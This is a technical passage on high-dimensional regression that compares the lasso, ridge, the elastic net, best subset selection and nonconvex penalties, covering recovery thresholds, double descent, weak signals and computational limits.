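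Least squares needs ‖Xd‖ to be positive for every nonzero d, which is impossible when p > n. The lasso needs this only for errors in the cone, which put at least a quarter of their total absolute size on the s relevant coefficients. Bickel and colleagues show that under this condition, no nonzero combination of 2s or fewer predictors equals zero. They also show that if every entry of XᵀX/n is within ε of the same entry of a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is μ, then κ² is at least μ − 16sε, so the condition holds when ε is below μ/(16s). For s = 10, this test requires the entries to agree to within μ/160, which is much stricter than necessary.

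Bickel and colleagues also prove bounds for targets that need not be exactly sparse, as long as a small number of predictors approximates them well. The approximation error appears in these bounds as an extra term. But sparsity depends on the choice of predictors, since a function may have a sparse formula in one set of predictors and a dense one in another set that spans the same space.

### Finding the right predictors

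Predicting well and selecting the right predictors are different goals, and selection is harder. Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found how many observations the lasso needs to pick out exactly the nonzero coefficients. For independent normal predictors the threshold is

n = 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

As the problem grows, the probability of success tends to one if n exceeds the threshold by any fixed proportion, and to zero if n is below it. With p = 10,000 and s = 10, the leading term 2s log p is 184, and the full expression is 195. So about 200 observations can be enough to find ten relevant predictors among 10,000.

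The nonzero coefficients must also be large enough to detect. The largest of p pure-noise estimates is about σ√(2 log p / n), which is 0.31σ for n = 195, and a true coefficient well below this is hard to distinguish from noise. *Slow Kill for Big Data Learning* (2023) reports simulations with n = 100, p = 5,000, ten nonzero coefficients and σ = 1. Every method compared performed poorly when the true coefficients were 0.2 or 0.4.

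### Correlated predictors and the elastic net

Correlation between predictors can make the lasso select the wrong ones even without noise. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular with length 1, and y = x₁ + x₂. A third predictor, also of length 1, is x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus an unrelated part. Then x₁ᵀy = x₂ᵀy = 1 but x₃ᵀy = 1.2, so the irrelevant predictor enters the lasso first. It also never leaves, because if the lasso used only x₁ and x₂, the KKT conditions would require x₁ᵀ(y − Xb̂) = x₂ᵀ(y − Xb̂) = λ. That would make x₃ᵀ(y − Xb̂) equal to 1.2λ, but the conditions allow at most λ. More data with the same correlations would not help.

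Wainwright's result for correlated predictors therefore assumes mutual incoherence, which means that when each irrelevant predictor is regressed on the relevant ones, the absolute values of its coefficients sum to less than 1. This rules out cases like this one, where they sum to 1.2.

Prediction suffers much less. In the example, b̂ approaches (1, 1, 0) as λ shrinks, so the fitted values become exact even though the selection is never right. There is also an error bound that holds for any correlations. Bounding ‖d‖₁ in step 2 by ‖b‖₁ + ‖b̂‖₁ makes the ‖b̂‖₁ terms combine into something negative, which leaves

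‖Xd‖²/n ≤ 3λ‖b‖₁/n = 12σ‖b‖₁√(log p / n)

This bound needs no restricted eigenvalue condition, but it shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n rather than 1/n. It applies even when two predictors are identical and only one is relevant. In that case d = (1, −1) lies in the cone and Xd = 0, so κ = 0 and the condition fails.

The elastic net is the usual response to correlated groups of predictors. It adds a ridge penalty to the lasso:

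½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖b‖²

As in ridge, the squared term makes the solution unique. In the earlier example, the outcome was 2, both predictors were 1, and any split of a total of 1 between the two coefficients solved the lasso. The elastic net with λ = λ₂ = 1 gives (1/3, 1/3).

The elastic net gives nearly identical predictors nearly identical coefficients. If predictors i and j have length 1 and their coefficients have the same sign, subtracting their KKT conditions gives λ₂(b̂ᵢ − b̂ⱼ) = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ(y − Xb̂). The right side is at most ‖y‖√(2(1 − ρ)) in absolute value, where ρ is their correlation, so a correlation near 1 makes the coefficients nearly equal. The lasso tends to keep one member of such a group and drop the others. When p > n, it also has a solution with at most n nonzero coefficients, a limit that does not apply to the elastic net. The only change coordinate descent needs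 for the elastic net is to divide by ‖xⱼ‖² + λ₂ instead of ‖xⱼ‖².

The second penalty also needs tuning, and it further shrinks coefficients that the lasso has already shrunk. It also doesn't identify which member of a group is the real cause. In the example above, x₃ still enters first, because the ridge penalty has zero slope when all coefficients are zero. *Slow Kill for Big Data Learning* compares the lasso and the elastic net under different correlation patterns. When correlation faded with the distance between predictors, the lasso missed 24% of the relevant ones and the elastic net 25%. When all pairs were equally correlated, both missed 95%, although the elastic net's prediction error was slightly lower (4.7 against 5.1). Nonconvex estimators can do better in such cases.

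### Ridge: bias and variance by direction

The eigenvectors of XᵀX are p perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue μⱼ measures how much the observed predictors vary along direction j. Let αⱼ be the component of the true b in that direction. Ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate of αⱼ by μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ), and its expected squared error is

λ²αⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ)² + σ²μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)²

The first term is the squared bias from shrinking the coefficient, and the second is the variance from the noise. If σ² = 1, αⱼ = 1 and λ = 1, the error in a strong direction with μⱼ = 100 is 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for least squares. In a weak direction with μⱼ = 0.01, it is 0.99, compared with 100. Ridge loses almost the whole signal in the weak direction but avoids the large variance of least squares. When p > n, at least p − n directions have μⱼ = 0. The data contain no information about the signal in these directions,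 and ridge sets those components of the estimate to zero.

Setting the derivative of the error to zero shows that the best penalty for direction j is λ = σ²/αⱼ², whatever its eigenvalue. If the signal is spread evenly over all p directions, each αⱼ² is ‖b‖²/p, and the same λ is best for all of them:

λ = pσ²/‖b‖²

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) proves that this choice is asymptotically optimal for predicting new data, including when the predictors are correlated.

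Ridge is poorly suited to a signal that lies mainly in directions in which the predictors vary little, because the penalty shrinks those directions most. Kim and Oh (2025) study this case for small datasets in *A Ridge Too Far*. They prove that lowering an already conservative penalty reduces the error when the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance. The lowered penalty λ can even be negative, as long as μⱼ + λ is positive for every eigenvalue μⱼ. A negative penalty is therefore ruled out when p > n, because some eigenvalues are zero.

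### The high-dimensional risk formula and double descent

The eigenvalues of XᵀX vary from sample to sample, but when n and p are large their overall effect is predictable. Let νⱼ be the variance of the predictors along direction j in the whole population, and now let αⱼ be the component of b along that population direction. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, presents a general formula for the excess risk of ridge:

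excess risk ≈ [n k² Σ νⱼαⱼ²/(νⱼ + k)² + σ²D] / (n − D)

where D = Σ νⱼ²/(νⱼ + k)², and the effective penalty k solves

n = λ/k + Σ νⱼ/(νⱼ + k)

The term with αⱼ² is the bias and the term with σ² is the variance. The formula resembles the one for a single direction, with k in place of λ. The effective penalty k can be positive even when λ is almost zero.

Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, so that every νⱼ is 1, and let λ shrink to zero. If p > n, the second equation gives k = p/n − 1. If p < n, k goes to zero, and λ/k tends to n − p. The excess risk becomes

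- σ²p/(n − p) for p < n,
- ‖b‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n) for p > n.

The table uses n = 100, signal strength ‖b‖² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.25. Each row has the same total signal, spread over p predictors. The last column is the excess risk at the best penalty, λ = pσ²/‖b‖² = p/4. Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 1.

| p | Bias, λ → 0 | Variance, λ → 0 | Excess risk, λ → 0 | Excess risk, best λ |
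|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.39 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Without a penalty, the risk rises to a peak at p = n and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. Researchers drew attention to it in neural networks, but *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proved that it also occurs in ordinary least squares. Least squares is convex, and the table assumes its exact solution, so double descent cannot be caused here by failing to find the minimum.

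The peak comes from fitting noise with barely enough predictors. At p = n, normally only one set of coefficients fits the data perfectly, noise included, and those coefficients can be huge because some eigenvalues of XᵀX are close to zero. Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues (2026), in *Large deviations for linear regressions*, show that the training loss reaches zero at the same point where the estimation error diverges. Beyond p = n there are many perfect fits, and the limit λ → 0 gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. As Hastie and colleagues explain, extra columns let this solution spread the same fit over more coefficients, which reduces its sum of squares and lowers the variance. The bias grows, because the estimate lies in an n-dimensional subspace that covers less and less of the p-dimensional space. For p > n in this example, the sum of bias and variance is lowest at p =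 200 and then rises towards 1.

A ridge penalty removes the peak because it limits the variance caused by small eigenvalues. The variance in one direction is σ²μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)², which reaches its maximum of σ²/(4λ) at μⱼ = λ, so the total over all p directions is at most pσ²/(4λ). At p = 100 and λ = 25 this bound is 0.25, however close to zero the eigenvalues are. The best λ is unknown in practice, but Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that does as well asymptotically.

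They also show that the best penalty is not always positive. When the signal is spread evenly over the directions, the best λ is above zero for every ratio of p to n. But when the predictors are many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the outcome, each new predictor adds information about those variables, and the risk can keep falling as p grows beyond n. With very many predictors, the best penalty in this model approaches zero. Montanari calls this effect self-induced regularization, because the many weak directions keep k above zero and so act as a penalty. The lowest risk can also occur beyond p = n if a small model omits relevant predictors, since a larger model includes some of them.

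The lasso has a similar peak when its penalty λ is too weak. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed the lasso by studying an equivalent simple network, for coefficients whose typical size falls as a power of their rank. With small λ, the excess risk peaks near n = p at a height proportional to λ^(−2/3). With the best λ, the excess risk falls at the fastest rate any method can achieve for such coefficients. Part of the derivation is heuristic, but simulations closely matched the results.

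Ridge cannot exploit sparsity. With p = 10,000 uncorrelated predictors and n = 1,000 observations, ridge leaves 1 − n/p = 90% of the signal unexplained even without noise, whether ten coefficients are nonzero or all of them are. When ten are nonzero, the lasso needs only a few hundred observations to estimate them well.

### Weak signals

The comparison is closer when the signal is not so clearly sparse. *The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) compares ridge, lasso and "pretesting", which keeps only estimates that pass a significance test, for estimating many separate effects. Ridge beat both when no effect was exactly zero, and generally did worse as the share of zeros rose. The lasso was the most robust, and it did best when the nonzero effects were moderately far from zero. Pretesting was preferable when they were far from zero.

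Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, examine a case where the lasso's robustness fails. Their baseline is the zero predictor, which sets every coefficient to zero. They call signals weak if this baseline is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its excess risk to the Bayes predictor's tends to 1. The Bayes predictor uses the true distribution of the coefficients, so no method has a lower average error. They prove that signals are weak when ‖b‖² shrinks towards zero, but not too quickly, while p/n stays away from zero. The proof assumes normal predictors that are at most moderately correlated, and it allows most coefficients to be exactly zero.

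Since the ratio tends to 1 for well-tuned ridge and lasso too, it cannot separate the methods. Shen and Xiu therefore study the difference between each method's error and the zero predictor's error, magnified so that it does not vanish. For ridge with uncorrelated predictors, a short calculation gives the main result. The best λ is very large when the signal is weak, so b̂ is close to Xᵀy/λ. The change in error compared with predicting zero is

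‖b̂ − b‖² − ‖b‖² = ‖b̂‖² − 2bᵀb̂ ≈ npσ²/λ² − 2n‖b‖²/λ

The first term is the error ridge adds by fitting noise, and the second is the reduction in error from fitting the signal. For large λ the reduction is larger, because it shrinks as 1/λ while the added error shrinks as 1/λ². At λ = pσ²/‖b‖², the best penalty given earlier, the error is n‖b‖⁴/(pσ²) lower than the zero predictor's. With less than half that penalty, ridge does worse than predicting zero, and as λ → 0 it does far worse. Shen and Xiu prove the result for correlated predictors as well, and show that cross-validation finds the right penalty even when the signal strength is unknown.

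The gain is small. The share of variance that ridge explains in new data is about (n/p)(R²)², where R² is the share that the true coefficients would explain. With n = 500, p = 300 and R² = 5%, this comes to roughly 0.4%.

For the lasso, Shen and Xiu prove that, with probability tending to one, no value of λ beats the zero predictor, which sets every coefficient to zero. With the same n and p, σ = 1 and 60 nonzero coefficients, a typical nonzero coefficient is about 0.03, while the standard error of each estimate is about 0.045 and the largest of 300 pure-noise estimates is about 0.15. A threshold high enough to exclude the noise also excludes nearly all the signal, and a lower one admits mostly false positives, which Shen and Xiu identify as the main source of the lasso's error. Ridge gives every predictor a small weight instead of selecting some, and the many tiny gains add up. Like the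 lasso, the elastic net does worse than ridge here.

Shen and Xiu extend the comparison to the sparsest possible case, with a single nonzero coefficient and X equal to the identity matrix. If that coefficient is small enough, then with high probability no λ makes the lasso more accurate than the zero estimate, while with probability at least one half some penalty makes ridge more accurate than the zero estimate. This result only weakly favours ridge, because the penalty that works depends on the noise in the particular sample.

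Their simulations use n = 500, p = 300 and 1,000 artificial datasets per setting, and choose both penalties by ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the median of the magnified difference from the zero predictor. A negative value means the method did better than the zero predictor. The scale differs between values of R².

| Average number of nonzero coefficients | R² | Lasso | Ridge | Datasets where lasso predicts exactly zero |
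|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5% | 0.00 | −0.54 | 400 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.00 | −0.50 | 360 |
| 15 | 5% | −0.31 | −0.39 | 255 |
| 6 | 5% | −2.05 | −0.23 | 215 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 432 |
| 60 | 50% | −0.41 | −0.30 | 0 |

With 60 or more nonzero coefficients and R² = 5%, the lasso was worse than the zero predictor in at least a quarter of the datasets. With six nonzero coefficients, it was far better than ridge, because the same total signal was split among fewer coefficients and each was larger. Lowering R² to 2% removed that advantage. The lasso and ridge then both had a median of zero, but ridge had better upper and lower quartiles.

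The same pattern appeared in more flexible methods, for which Shen and Xiu have no theorems. At R² = 5%, random forests, which average many decision trees grown on random subsets of the data, beat the zero predictor in more than half of the datasets. Boosted trees, which add small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, did not. With 60 nonzero coefficients, the forests used all 300 predictors on average and the boosted trees used 28. Shen and Xiu also trained networks with 16 hidden units on a nonlinear version of the data. Networks trained with a penalty on squared weights beat the zero predictor in most datasets, while those trained with a penalty on absolute weights did much worse. At R² = 50%, both tree methods clearly beat the zero predictor.

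### Six economic datasets

Shen and Xiu then ran all these methods on six real datasets. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced squared error on new data compared with a simple benchmark, so a negative number means the method did worse than the benchmark. For two datasets they also used a stronger benchmark that includes the most obvious predictors.

| Outcome | Ridge | Lasso | Random forest | Boosted trees | Network, squared penalty | Network, absolute penalty |
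|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market return, yearly | 0.80 | −12.19 | 1.30 | −14.21 | 1.41 | −10.31 |
| Individual stock returns, monthly | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| US industrial production growth | 15.29 | 15.40 | 25.04 | 16.44 | 16.94 | 19.09 |
| The same, beyond its own past values | 3.49 | 3.69 | 9.08 | 1.11 | 7.09 | 5.39 |
| Economic growth of 90 countries | 6.58 | −14.58 | 9.03 | 1.28 | 4.00 | 1.92 |
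| Murder rates in US states | 0.48 | −1.01 | −1.75 | −5.07 | 0.49 | −6.77 |
| Court rulings on seized property | 26.27 | 20.37 | 27.69 | 16.44 | 23.87 | 23.37 |
| The same, beyond basic case counts | 1.89 | −3.43 | 2.86 | −6.45 | 1.11 | −1.73 |

Ridge beat the lasso in six of the eight comparisons, and the two were nearly tied on industrial production. Least squares without a penalty did worse than the benchmark everywhere, by 81% on the yearly market return and by over 100 times the benchmark's error on murder rates. The datasets vary greatly in size. The market data have 74 yearly observations and 16 predictors, while the individual stock data have 920 predictors and an average of more than 6,200 stocks per month.

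Some of these differences vary widely across test splits. Ridge's gain of 0.48% on murder rates has a standard deviation of 0.84. A few extreme splits cause most of the lasso's loss on country growth, and without them its score is −0.56%, still well below ridge's. Small gains can still be valuable in finance. Shen and Xiu simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the tenth with the lowest. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility, was 1.64 for ridge and 2.13 for the network with the squared penalty.

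Ridge can beat the lasso whether the truth is sparse or dense, so the lasso's losses do not show that economic outcomes depend on a large number of predictors. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri had used five similar datasets to argue that sparsity in economics may be an illusion. But in the simulations, ridge can win when 80% of the coefficients are exactly zero, if the other 20% are small. With the same share of zeros and R² = 50%, the lasso wins. The comparison therefore depends on the size of the individual coefficients as well as on how many are nonzero.

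The court data show the same pattern. The lasso had a gain of 20.37% over a benchmark that only predicts the average. Once the benchmark included whether a court had any cases and how many decisions it made, the lasso's gain fell to −3.43%, while ridge's stayed positive. The added variables had accounted for the strong signals, and the lasso could not use the weak ones that remained.

The result is equally ambiguous when the lasso selects no variables. When earlier researchers applied it to the murder data, it kept none of the 284 control variables, which could mean that the controls are irrelevant or that their effects are too small to detect in 576 observations. More data would help tell these cases apart. In the simulated example with 60 nonzero coefficients of about 0.03, the noise threshold σ√(2 log p / n) falls to that size only when n is about 13,000, or 26 times the size of Shen and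 Xiu's sample.

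## What do convex penalties give up?

The lasso is a convex substitute for best subset selection, which looks for the best fit that uses a limited number of predictors. The lasso is easier to solve, but it shrinks the coefficients it keeps, and with some correlated predictors it misses a sparse solution that an exhaustive search would find. Other fast algorithms recover part of the lost accuracy, but no known fast algorithm recovers all of it, and several conditional theorems suggest that none exists.

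### Best subset selection and its convex substitute

Best subset selection minimises ½‖y − Xb‖² over all b with at most s nonzero coefficients. For any fixed set of s predictors, this is ordinary least squares. The problem is hard because there are so many possible sets, about 2.7×10³³ when p = 10,000 and s = 10.

A better search algorithm may not help in the worst case, because finding the sparsest b within a given error tolerance is NP-hard. Natarajan proved this in 1995, as Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026) recount in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

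A short argument shows this for perfect fits. Given 3q elements and a list of three-element groups, deciding whether some q of the groups cover every element exactly once is a classic NP-complete problem. Let each group be a predictor that is 1 for its members and 0 elsewhere, and set every outcome to 1. Each predictor is nonzero for only three outcomes, so q predictors can fit all 3q outcomes perfectly only if their groups don't overlap. Finding such a fit therefore solves the covering problem.

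The lasso replaces the number of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values. For a single coefficient b between −1 and 1, the count is 0 when b is zero and 1 otherwise. A convex function that never exceeds the count is at most 0 at zero and at most 1 at either end, so it cannot rise above the straight lines between those points. The highest such function is |b|, so the lasso penalty is the closest convex approximation to the count from below on this range.

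### Shrinkage bias

With orthonormal predictors, best subset selection keeps every least-squares coefficient above a threshold and sets the others to zero. The lasso does the same with threshold λ, but it also shrinks each coefficient it keeps toward zero by λ. In high dimensions, λ has to be large to exclude noise, so the shrinkage is large too. With n = 1,000, p = 10,000, σ = 1 and nearly uncorrelated predictors, the largest pure-noise estimate is about 0.14, so a lasso that excludes the noise shrinks each real coefficient it keeps by about 0.14. Over ten large coefficients, the squared bias totals about 0.18, while least squares on the right ten predictors has a total squared error of about 0.01.

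A smaller λ reduces the bias but lets irrelevant predictors into the model. Refitting the selected predictors by least squares removes the shrinkage but works well only if the selection is good.

Shrinkage is also useful when signals are weak. When the estimate of a zero coefficient barely passes the threshold, best subset keeps it at full size, while the lasso shrinks it close to zero. Suppose 10% of the coefficients equal the same positive number and the rest are zero, with orthonormal predictors and σ = 1. The table gives the average squared error per coefficient for each method at its best possible threshold.

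| Size of the nonzero coefficients | Predicting zero | Lasso | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Best subset selection cannot beat the zero predictor at any threshold when the nonzero coefficients equal 2, but when they equal 6, its error is little more than a third of the lasso's.

### Exact subset selection by mixed-integer programming

Modern solvers can often find the best subset without trying them all. They attach a variable zⱼ to each predictor, equal to 1 if the predictor is in the model and 0 otherwise, and minimise the squared error subject to

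−Mzⱼ ≤ bⱼ ≤ Mzⱼ and z₁ + … + zₚ ≤ s

where M is a bound on the size of any coefficient. If the zⱼ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes convex, and the constraints reduce to |bⱼ| ≤ M and Σ|bⱼ| ≤ Ms. The second of these is the lasso's bound. The solver uses the minimum of this convex problem as a lower bound. It then splits the problem in two by fixing one zⱼ at 0 or at 1, computes a new bound for each half, and discards any part whose bound is above the best solution found so far. The remaining gap certifies how close that solution is to the optimum, as the duality gap does for the lasso, but closing it can take exponentially many splits.

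In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2016) solved best subset problems with n in the thousands and p in the hundreds to proven optimality within minutes. They found near-optimal solutions in similar time with n in the hundreds and p in the thousands. In their experiments, best subset selection gave sparser models than the lasso and predicted better.

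Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) then ran a wider comparison in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of Xb divided by σ²) from 0.05 to 6, so the true coefficients explained between 5% and 86% of the variance in the outcome. Best subset selection generally predicted better at high ratios and the lasso at low ones, as in the table above. Forward stepwise selection, which adds one predictor at a time and takes far less computation, performed about as well as best subset selection throughout. A simplified relaxed lasso, which averages the lasso coefficients with a least-squares refit of the same predictors and tunes the weights, performed best overall. It matched the lasso at low ratios and best subset selection at high ones, using only a lasso fit and a least-squares refit instead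 of an exact search.

### Nonconvex penalties

A different way to avoid the bias is to use a penalty that stops growing once a coefficient is large. The minimax concave penalty (MCP), due to Zhang (2010), starts with the lasso's slope λ at zero, and its slope falls steadily until it vanishes at aλ:

P(t) = λt − t²/(2a) for 0 ≤ t ≤ aλ, and P(t) = aλ²/2 for larger t

The older SCAD penalty (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), which Fan and Li proposed in 2001, keeps the slope λ up to t = λ and then lets it fall to zero at aλ. For orthonormal predictors with λ = 1 and a = 3, and a best-subset threshold of 1, the estimates are:

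| Least-squares coefficient | Lasso | SCAD | MCP | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both penalties shrink small coefficients as the lasso does, but leave large ones alone. Because the penalties curve downwards, the objective may have several local minima when p > n, and a solver may stop at the wrong one. Loh and Wainwright (2015) proved in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity* that this often does not matter, because every stationary point (where the slopes of the squared error and the penalty balance) can be close to the true coefficients. For MCP, the proof extends the one for the lasso. Let d = b̂ − b be the error at a stationary point b̂, and write P(b) for the total penalty on b.

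1. Since the slopes balance at b̂, ‖Xd‖² = eᵀXd − zᵀd, where z is the list of penalty slopes at b̂.
2. The penalty becomes convex if we add ‖b‖²/(2a) to it. This implies −zᵀd ≤ P(b) − P(b̂) + ‖d‖²/(2a), so the curvature of the penalty adds only the last term to what a convex penalty would give.
3. Choose λ at least twice the largest |xⱼᵀe|, as for the lasso. Then eᵀXd ≤ (λ/2)‖d‖₁, which is at most ½P(d) + ‖d‖²/(4a).
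4. Combining these and dropping the negative terms gives ‖Xd‖² − 3‖d‖²/(4a) ≤ (3/2)λ√s‖d‖.

If ‖Xd‖² ≥ α‖d‖² for some α above 3/(4a), it follows that

‖d‖ ≤ 6λ√s / (4α − 3/a)

The condition on α is a form of restricted strong convexity. The penalty curves downwards by at most 1/a, and the condition requires the squared error to curve upwards by more than 3/(4a) in the directions that errors can take. Loh and Wainwright assume a version of it for errors whose absolute values have a bounded sum, and they limit the search to coefficients whose absolute values also have a bounded sum. With columns of length √n, the bound gives a squared error of order σ²s log p / n, the same rate as for the lasso.

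An example with one predictor of length 1 shows how spurious local minima can be harmless. Suppose λ = 1, a = 0.8 and the least-squares coefficient is 0.9. The objective has a spurious local minimum of 0.405 at b = 0 and its global minimum of 0.400 at b = 0.9. But if λ is at least twice the noise, the true coefficient is between 0.4 and 1.4, and neither minimizer is far from it by the standard of the bound.

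When restricted strong convexity fails, how close the solver gets to the global minimum matters again. Liu and Ye (2019), in *High-Dimensional Learning under Approximate Sparsity*, bound the excess risk for MCP without assuming restricted strong convexity. Their bound applies to stationary points that satisfy a second-order condition, and it grows with the gap between the objective and its global minimum. They suggest starting the solver at the lasso solution. If it reaches such a point with an objective no higher than the lasso solution's, the excess risk shrinks roughly as √(log p)/n^(1/3). This rate is slower than those that hold under restricted strong convexity, and the result doesn't bound the error in the coefficients.

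### The best possible convex penalty

In general, replacing the absolute value with another convex penalty cannot fix the lasso's bias, as Celentano and Montanari (2019) prove in *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties*. They assume that the entries of X are independent standard normal, a setting that suits the lasso well, and that n and p grow in a fixed ratio. They also assume that the statistician knows the distribution of the coefficients, but not which predictor has which coefficient.

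Celentano and Montanari's result covers convex penalties that don't change when the coefficients are reordered, including ridge, the lasso and the elastic net. It doesn't cover penalties that depend on the order of the predictors, such as those that favour similar coefficients for neighbouring predictors. When n < p, the penalties must also meet a technical condition, which they verify for most standard families.

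The proof reduces the regression to a simpler problem, estimating each coefficient from its own noisy measurement. With coefficients of typical size 1/√p, it is as if we observed √p·bⱼ plus normal noise of variance τ², where

(n/p)τ² = σ² + ‖b̂ − b‖²

The effective noise in each measurement, with standard deviation τ, includes the errors in all the other coefficients. With a convex penalty, an estimate never changes by more than its measurement does. The optimal estimate is the posterior mean, which can change much faster. If √p·bⱼ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the posterior mean has slope 1/(4τ²) at the midpoint, which exceeds 1 whenever τ < ½. An estimate from a convex penalty cannot move from 0 to 1 that fast, so its errors are larger, and these errors increase τ.

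Bayes-AMP, an approximate message passing algorithm, resembles proximal gradient but replaces soft thresholding with the posterior mean and adds a multiple of the previous residual as a correction. Each iteration takes about as long as one of proximal gradient. Celentano and Montanari prove that no convex penalty in their class beats it asymptotically. With noisy data, the best convex penalty matches Bayes-AMP if and only if the noisy measurements have a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Normally distributed coefficients always meet this condition, and ridge is optimal for them. Sparse coefficients fail it once τ is small enough, so a gap opens between the best convex penalty and Bayes-AMP as n/p grows. More data let Bayes-AMP exploit finer details of the distribution than convex penalties can.

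In one simulation with p = 2,000, n = 740 and no noise, 70% of the coefficients were zero, 15% were 0.2/√p and 15% were 1/√p. Bayes-AMP recovered every coefficient in 495 of 500 datasets. The convex method searched the smallest convex set containing all rearrangements of the true coefficients, but it never recovered the true coefficients. Its median squared error was 17% of the error from setting every coefficient to the average, close to the theoretical limit of 18% for any convex penalty in the class.

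Another simulation shows how much of the gap a fast algorithm closes and how much remains. Again p was 2,000, but 10% of the coefficients were 1/√p, 10% were −1/√p and the rest were zero, and the data were noisy. The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest any method could achieve with unlimited computation.

| n | Best convex penalty compared with Bayes-AMP | Bayes-AMP compared with the Bayes-optimal error |
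|---|---|---|
| 900 | Equal | Worse |
| 1,000 and 1,200 | Worse | Worse |
| 1,500 | Worse | Equal |

With 1,500 observations, the whole loss is due to convexity, and a polynomial-time algorithm avoids it. With 900, Bayes-AMP has the same shortfall, so convexity adds no further loss. Celentano and Montanari conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm has a lower asymptotic error than Bayes-AMP, but their theorem supports this only by ruling out one large family of competitors. The precise version of the conjecture also requires some noise, because Gamarnik and Zadik have shown that lattice methods can recover rational coefficients from a single noiseless observation.

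Bayes-AMP is less practical than these results suggest, because it needs the distribution of the coefficients and its convergence in finite samples is very sensitive to the distribution of X. Celentano and Montanari suspect that it is safer to fit the model with a convex penalty and then apply the posterior-mean rule once. They conjecture that this nearly closes the gap to Bayes-AMP when the signal is strong. When the signal is weak, the gap is already small, since for a fixed n/p the difference between the error of the best convex penalty and the Bayes-optimal error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the signal-to-noise ratio.

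### A correlated design that defeats the lasso

The lasso can do much worse when predictors are correlated. Take 5,000 pairs of predictors. In pair i, the first predictor uᵢ is standard normal and the second is uᵢ + 0.001gᵢ, where gᵢ is another independent standard normal variable. Let the outcome be g₁, with no noise. Since g₁ is 1,000 times the difference between the two predictors in the first pair, their coefficients are −1,000 and 1,000, and all the others are zero. An exhaustive search over the 50 million possible pairs of predictors finds these coefficients from three observations, because no other pair fits all three exactly.

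The lasso fails with 1,000 observations, whatever the value of λ. The 5,000 variables uᵢ can fit any 1,000 outcomes exactly, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most about 35. The lasso's coefficients cannot have a larger sum, because this exact fit would then have a lower objective. So the coefficient on u₁ + 0.001g₁ is at most 35, and that variable contributes at most 0.035g₁ to the prediction. This leaves at least 93% of the variance of the outcome unexplained. With 4,000 observations, the same calculation leaves at least 74% unexplained.

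The problem is still easy for other methods. A computer can run fifty million small regressions in minutes. We could also replace the second predictor in each pair with a thousand times the difference between the two. That leaves a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, which the lasso finds easily. *On the Power of Preconditioning in Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) studies such changes of variables and points out more generally that a problem may still be tractable when the lasso fails on it.

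### Computational lower bounds

It is not known whether any polynomial-time algorithm predicts well for every X and every sparse b with far fewer than p observations. Exhaustive search needs only about s log p observations, but its running time grows as pˢ. All the known evidence that fast algorithms cannot match exhaustive search depends on unproved assumptions.

Natarajan's theorem needs only P ≠ NP, which remains open. Foster, Karloff and Thaler extended it in 2015 to algorithms that may use many more than s predictors and accept a larger error. According to Lin and colleagues, their result assumes that no randomised algorithm solves every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, or 2 to a power of log N for inputs of size N. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not contradict this assumption, because the new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete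 problem, is still far slower than quasi-polynomial (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, constructed a design matrix X, with s about p/4, on which no polynomial-time algorithm with s-sparse output improves on the lasso's prediction error. They assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, and no one had refuted this assumption as of December 2026. The theorem does not cover estimators with dense output, which could in principle predict well.

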